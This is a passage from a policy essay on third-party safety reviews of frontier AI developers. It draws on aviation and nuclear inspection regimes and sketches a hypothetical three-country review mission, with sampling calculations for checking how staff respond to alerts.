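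*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower kind of review. Reviewers would check whether a company follows its safety framework, which is its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, but not whether the plan is good enough. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025. In the most thorough version of the proposal, reviewers would check compliance every 12 months, and the company would delay certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it complied in key areas.

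Homewood and colleagues suggest turning vague promises into specific controls. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Reviewers could then ask whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff reconsider the threats every quarter. These questions resemble ICAO's and have the same weakness, because a company can appoint two monitors who never read the safety case.

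### Certifying countries instead

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows more directly from ICAO. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would supervise its own developers, and the new body would check whether the regulator met international standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

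These bans are costly, so each government would be tempted to leave them to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore consider making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing from an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. They cite a study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Countries with leading AI companies should find this arrangement easier to accept because it would keep foreign inspectors out of developers' offices. But it requires a regulator to inspect. ICAO could audit governments because nearly all of them already had an aviation authority, while few have a body with power over frontier developers. For now, reviewers can learn more by visiting companies.

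### Why an "IAEA for AI" would not be enough

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check whether states are diverting nuclear material. It rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible for AI, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware receive a low rating because they would need an international body with the power to demand them.

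These tools come from nuclear safeguards, which are meant to detect concealment, not from the IAEA's safety reviews. An inventory might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it could not show whether anyone there responds to alarms. The tools would be most useful for finding out which developers need a review.

Facts alone may not settle a dispute either. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports such a body but points out that Iran was bombed in 2025 even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it. He also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors might easily track the world's ten largest data centres yet miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research. Such a change could take minutes, whereas the 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb.

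*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) adds the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice but depends on governments to punish violations. The organisation suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, and Russia then blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. The essay builds on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which contains five case studies of security agreements.

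Iran and Syria had strong reasons to deceive inspectors, but an AI developer with poor monitoring at weekends may not have noticed the problem and may be glad to hear about it. The difficulty of enforcing arms control is therefore only weak evidence against safety reviews. It is stronger evidence that a safety review can't be relied on to catch a developer that is determined to cheat.

### Which lessons carry over

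The next table grades nine inferences from the aviation and nuclear records. "Well supported" means the evidence comes from several programmes or hosts and the reasons the inference held there should also apply to AI developers. "Suggestive" means the evidence comes from a few cases or an important difference might weaken the inference. "Mere analogy" means the inference sounds reasonable, but the conditions that made it work elsewhere are missing.

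| Part of the review | Inference for AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Reviewers should start with a short common list of company practices | Suggestive |
| Invitation or duty | Voluntary reviews will miss some developers that most need one | Well supported |
| Access | Documents that the company selects will not reveal bad practice reliably | Well supported |
| Qualified reviewers | Developers can lend staff to review their rivals | Mere analogy |
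| Specific findings | A developer is likelier to act on a precise request with a deadline | Suggestive |
| Return visit | Someone must check, because hosts leave many findings unfinished | Well supported |
| Publication | Publishing open findings will put pressure on developers | Suggestive |
| Consequence | The threat of lost sales will move a developer that ignores criticism | Suggestive |
| Help for weak hosts | Foreign experts can strengthen a regulator that lacks staff | Suggestive |

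### Unsettled standards and reluctant hosts

ICAO's auditors can tell a state what it has failed to do because the member states agreed on the requirements first. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no audit criteria that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Reviewers could use each company's own safety framework, but then a company that promises little will pass easily. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI even described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative".

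*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommends emphasising governance rules that will stay useful and adjusting technical rules as AI changes. ICAO's experience supports keeping some review questions fixed, since a new set of questions cut Thailand's score by more than four points without an audit. One lasting question might be whether a named person can stop a training run at any hour. Reviewers would have to reconsider every few months whether a particular test still measures a model's hacking ability. All the established programmes have an agreed standard, but nobody has compared them with reviews that lack one, so this lesson is only suggestive.

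The case for a duty to host reviews is stronger. By 1991, OSART teams had not reviewed any of the Soviet Union's 16 Chernobyl-type reactors. If reviews are voluntary, an AI developer that expects a bad report can also decline to host one. Hosts can cooperate even when a review is compulsory. Belgium had to accept an outside review of its regulator and closed 69 per cent of the findings.

American authorities could review American developers more easily than foreigners could, which is a serious argument against cross-border review. But a domestic regulator can become too dependent on the company it supervises. Brundage and colleagues write that the FAA let Boeing itself certify 96 per cent of the parts for the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests reported undue pressure from managers. Foreign reviewers have less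 reason to protect a leading American developer, though they may want to help developers from their own country.

The host may also be both a company and a state, as when a developer runs models for an army. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because civilian AI laws often exempt them and the rules that do apply are often unpublished. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI. A developer could therefore avoid review of a risky project by placing it under a military contract. Reviewers could at least ask the company to declare what share of its computing the review does not cover.

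### Access to secrets

Pakistan's pilot licences and the earthquake data for Japan's Hamaoka plant both looked acceptable on paper. Documents could mislead reviewers of AI developers in the same way, so reviewers need to choose records themselves, interview staff and watch people work. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation, or because they profit when the company releases a model. They suggest private interviews and whistleblower protection.

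However, visitors pose a greater security risk to an AI developer than to a power plant, because a reactor can't be carried away, while a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has the whole model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

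This is harder when reviewers come from another country. Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries may use an international body to learn secrets, as some believe happened at the IAEA. Brundage and colleagues say export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see. OSART keeps the host's nationals off the team, but an AI mission might need a host national to examine material that its foreign members legally cannot.

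To limit the risk, reviewers can work on the company's premises and equipment while the company logs which files they open. A "clean team" can read the most sensitive records and pass on only its conclusions. Anthropic already gives METR's staff employee-like access, so secrecy justifies controlling a visit but not refusing it. The main drawback is that readers have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence.

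### Peers who are also competitors

A Romanian nuclear plant does not compete for customers with a Japanese one, so WANO can send engineers from one to review the other. The few frontier AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, and an engineer who spent three weeks reviewing a rival could learn which of its research had failed and when its next model was due.

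Competition law adds another difficulty. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They argue that the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work.

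*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit over an alleged slowdown, not over safety reviews. It reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A review therefore looks legally safer if an independent team conducts it and the company alone decides what to do afterward than if rivals conduct it. If engineers from three competitors advised a fourth company to delay a model, and it did, a court might see something closer to collusion. INPO's annual meeting, where chief executives see one another's grades, would be especially hard for AI developers to copy.

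A mission without peers from rival companies must find its experts elsewhere. Homewood and colleagues judge that specialist evaluators such as METR know frontier AI well but lack experience of compliance reviews, while large accounting firms have that experience but lack the knowledge of frontier AI. A team drawn from both could cover both areas. Former employees of developers could advise on technical questions, but Brundage and colleagues would not let anyone with shares in a company lead its audit.

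### Findings that go out of date

Japan did little about the vague 2007 suggestion that it "continue to develop" its approach to severe accidents, while Thailand closed 36 findings listed by American reviewers in about four months. Precise wording probably helps, but Thailand also stood to regain a market, and Japan left even a clear finding about inspections unresolved.

The case for a return visit is stronger. Plants reviewed by OSART had fully resolved only about half of their findings by the follow-up visit, and Britain still had 20 open findings more than four years after its first mission. Without a second visit, outsiders would have known little about the unfinished work.

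Nuclear follow-up intervals are probably too long for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and count the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, growth over a given wait would be:

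growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

For an 18-month wait, this gives 2⁵, or a 32-fold rise.

| Wait | Where reviewers use or propose it | Rise in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | More frequent option for AI governance audits | 3-fold |
| 12 months | Interval that Homewood and colleagues propose | 10-fold |
| 18 months | Typical OSART follow-up | 32-fold |
| 24 months | WANO follow-up; earliest usual IRRS follow-up | About 100-fold |

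Public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. A 32-fold rise would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The trend may slow, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But reviewers who returned after 18 months would be checking safeguards built for much weaker systems.

The best counter-argument is that companies change more slowly than their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates how quickly different audit results go out of date. Results about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, results about access controls and monitoring last longer, and results about who makes decisions last longest. For example, a finding that nobody has the authority to stop a training run remains true however many models the company trains.

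This is a good reason to concentrate foreign visits on organisation and leave most model tests to continuous or automated checks. But the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a practice that stays the same can become inadequate as models improve. For example, a rule that an engineer must read every code change works only until AI agents write more changes than the engineers can read. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine annual or six-monthly governance reviews with extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident.

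If reviewers return sooner, the host has less time to fix what they found. Nuclear plants may need to order equipment or retrain crews, whereas OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that American government testers had found. An early return visit would be fair for checking software faults, but less fair when a finding requires the developer to set up a new department.

### Publicity, penalties and help

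ICAO's red flag seems to have prompted Thailand to reorganise its aviation authority, but Haiti's safety concern stayed unresolved for years. Publicity might work better on AI developers, because their business customers can switch to a rival. But nobody has shown that customers would switch over an unresolved safety finding, and few air passengers check the European blacklist. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company's public summary may omit the worst findings, and suggest that the reviewers write it instead.

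A financial penalty would be harder to impose on AI developers than on airlines. When the FAA downgrades a country, the United States usually has much less to lose than that country does. Most leading AI developers are American, and a smaller country that banned one would deprive its own businesses of some of the best models. The European Union can use fines, and its market is large enough to matter to developers. Smaller countries would do better to act together, or to start by refusing to buy a developer's products for their ministries.

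Mexico and Thailand recovered their aviation ratings with the help of foreign experts. Frontier AI developers rarely lack money or skilled staff, but governments hosting reviews are more likely to. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of states that cannot do it themselves. As in aviation, those states would still need to train their own staff.

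### A three-country mission to one developer

Suppose Britain, France and Japan want to review an American developer, and they limit the review to how the company supervises the AI agents its own staff use. A small group like this may get better access than a worldwide body could. The forum essay *Who watches the watchers* argues that arms-control agreements between two parties tended to include real inspection, while broader ones gave members more consultation and less access.

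The three governments make hosting the mission a condition of selling new AI models to their ministries. This copies the FAA, which automatically gives a Category 2 rating to certain countries that do not admit its inspectors within 60 days. The team sets the core scope, which covers monitoring, incident response and the authority to shut agents down. The company can add subjects but not remove them, because Japan's 2007 review left out emergency preparedness and fuel factories.

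Each country supplies four reviewers, drawn from government AI institutes, specialist evaluators and auditors with experience in other industries. None works for a rival or owns shares in the host company. An American evaluator examines any records that export controls bar the others from seeing. The governments pay the reviewers so that they do not depend on the company for their next contract. The twelve reviewers spend three weeks on site, a total of 36 person-weeks.

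Reviewers use company laptops on company premises. They choose which records to read, and they interview staff without managers present. They record every refusal of access. If the company gives no good reason for a refusal, they assume the worst about the point in question, as financial auditors may do.

| Time from the start of the visit | What happens | Lesson behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | The company assesses itself and declares known problems | OSART separates these from the team's own findings, which shows more clearly what the visit added |
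| Weeks 1 to 3 | The team works on site and agrees the facts with staff | Managers find it harder to dispute facts their staff have accepted |
| Week 5 | The company receives the final report, with a person and a deadline for each finding | Nobody had to meet a deadline for the findings Japan received in 2007 |
| Month 2 | The governments publish the findings | OSART reports can become public after 90 days |
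| Month 3 | Two reviewers check urgent technical repairs | AI task length would have risen almost 2-fold |
| Month 6 | Four reviewers return, two of them new to the company | People who wrote a finding may want to believe it worked |
| Month 12 | A new review begins, or earlier after a serious incident | ICAO's scores stay the same between visits even if oversight gets worse |

The public list shows each finding, its deadline and, later, whether the company has resolved it. Findings marked "satisfactory progress" are listed separately and do not count as resolved. The company can ask the team to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the team decides what to remove and marks each removal. The three governments and the company's board receive the full text. Unlike a state that hosts an OSART mission, the company cannot block publication.

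If a serious finding is still open after six months, all three governments stop buying the developer's new models until it is closed. France also sends the evidence to the European Commission, which has its own legal powers. The governments commit to this before the visit so that none of them can quietly make an exception for a company it hopes will build a data centre in its country.

Now suppose the reviewers pick 60 serious alerts at random from the past three months. If staff had ignored 5 per cent of all such alerts, the chance of finding at least one ignored alert in the sample would be:

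1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954, or about 95 per cent

They find four, all from weekends. In their report, they ask the head of security to make sure that someone investigates every serious alert within four hours, and they give the company 30 days. Two weeks later, the company sends in a new weekend rota. In many aviation audits, a document like this would provide much of the evidence needed to close a finding.

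Here the reviewers wait for the three-month check and draw 60 new alerts, including many from weekends. This time staff have investigated them all. If staff were still ignoring four in every 60, a sample with none ignored would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so practice has very probably changed. The team also triggers a harmless false alarm at three o'clock on a Sunday morning and times the response, because a company that expects reviewers to sample its records may take more care over keeping records than responding to alarms.
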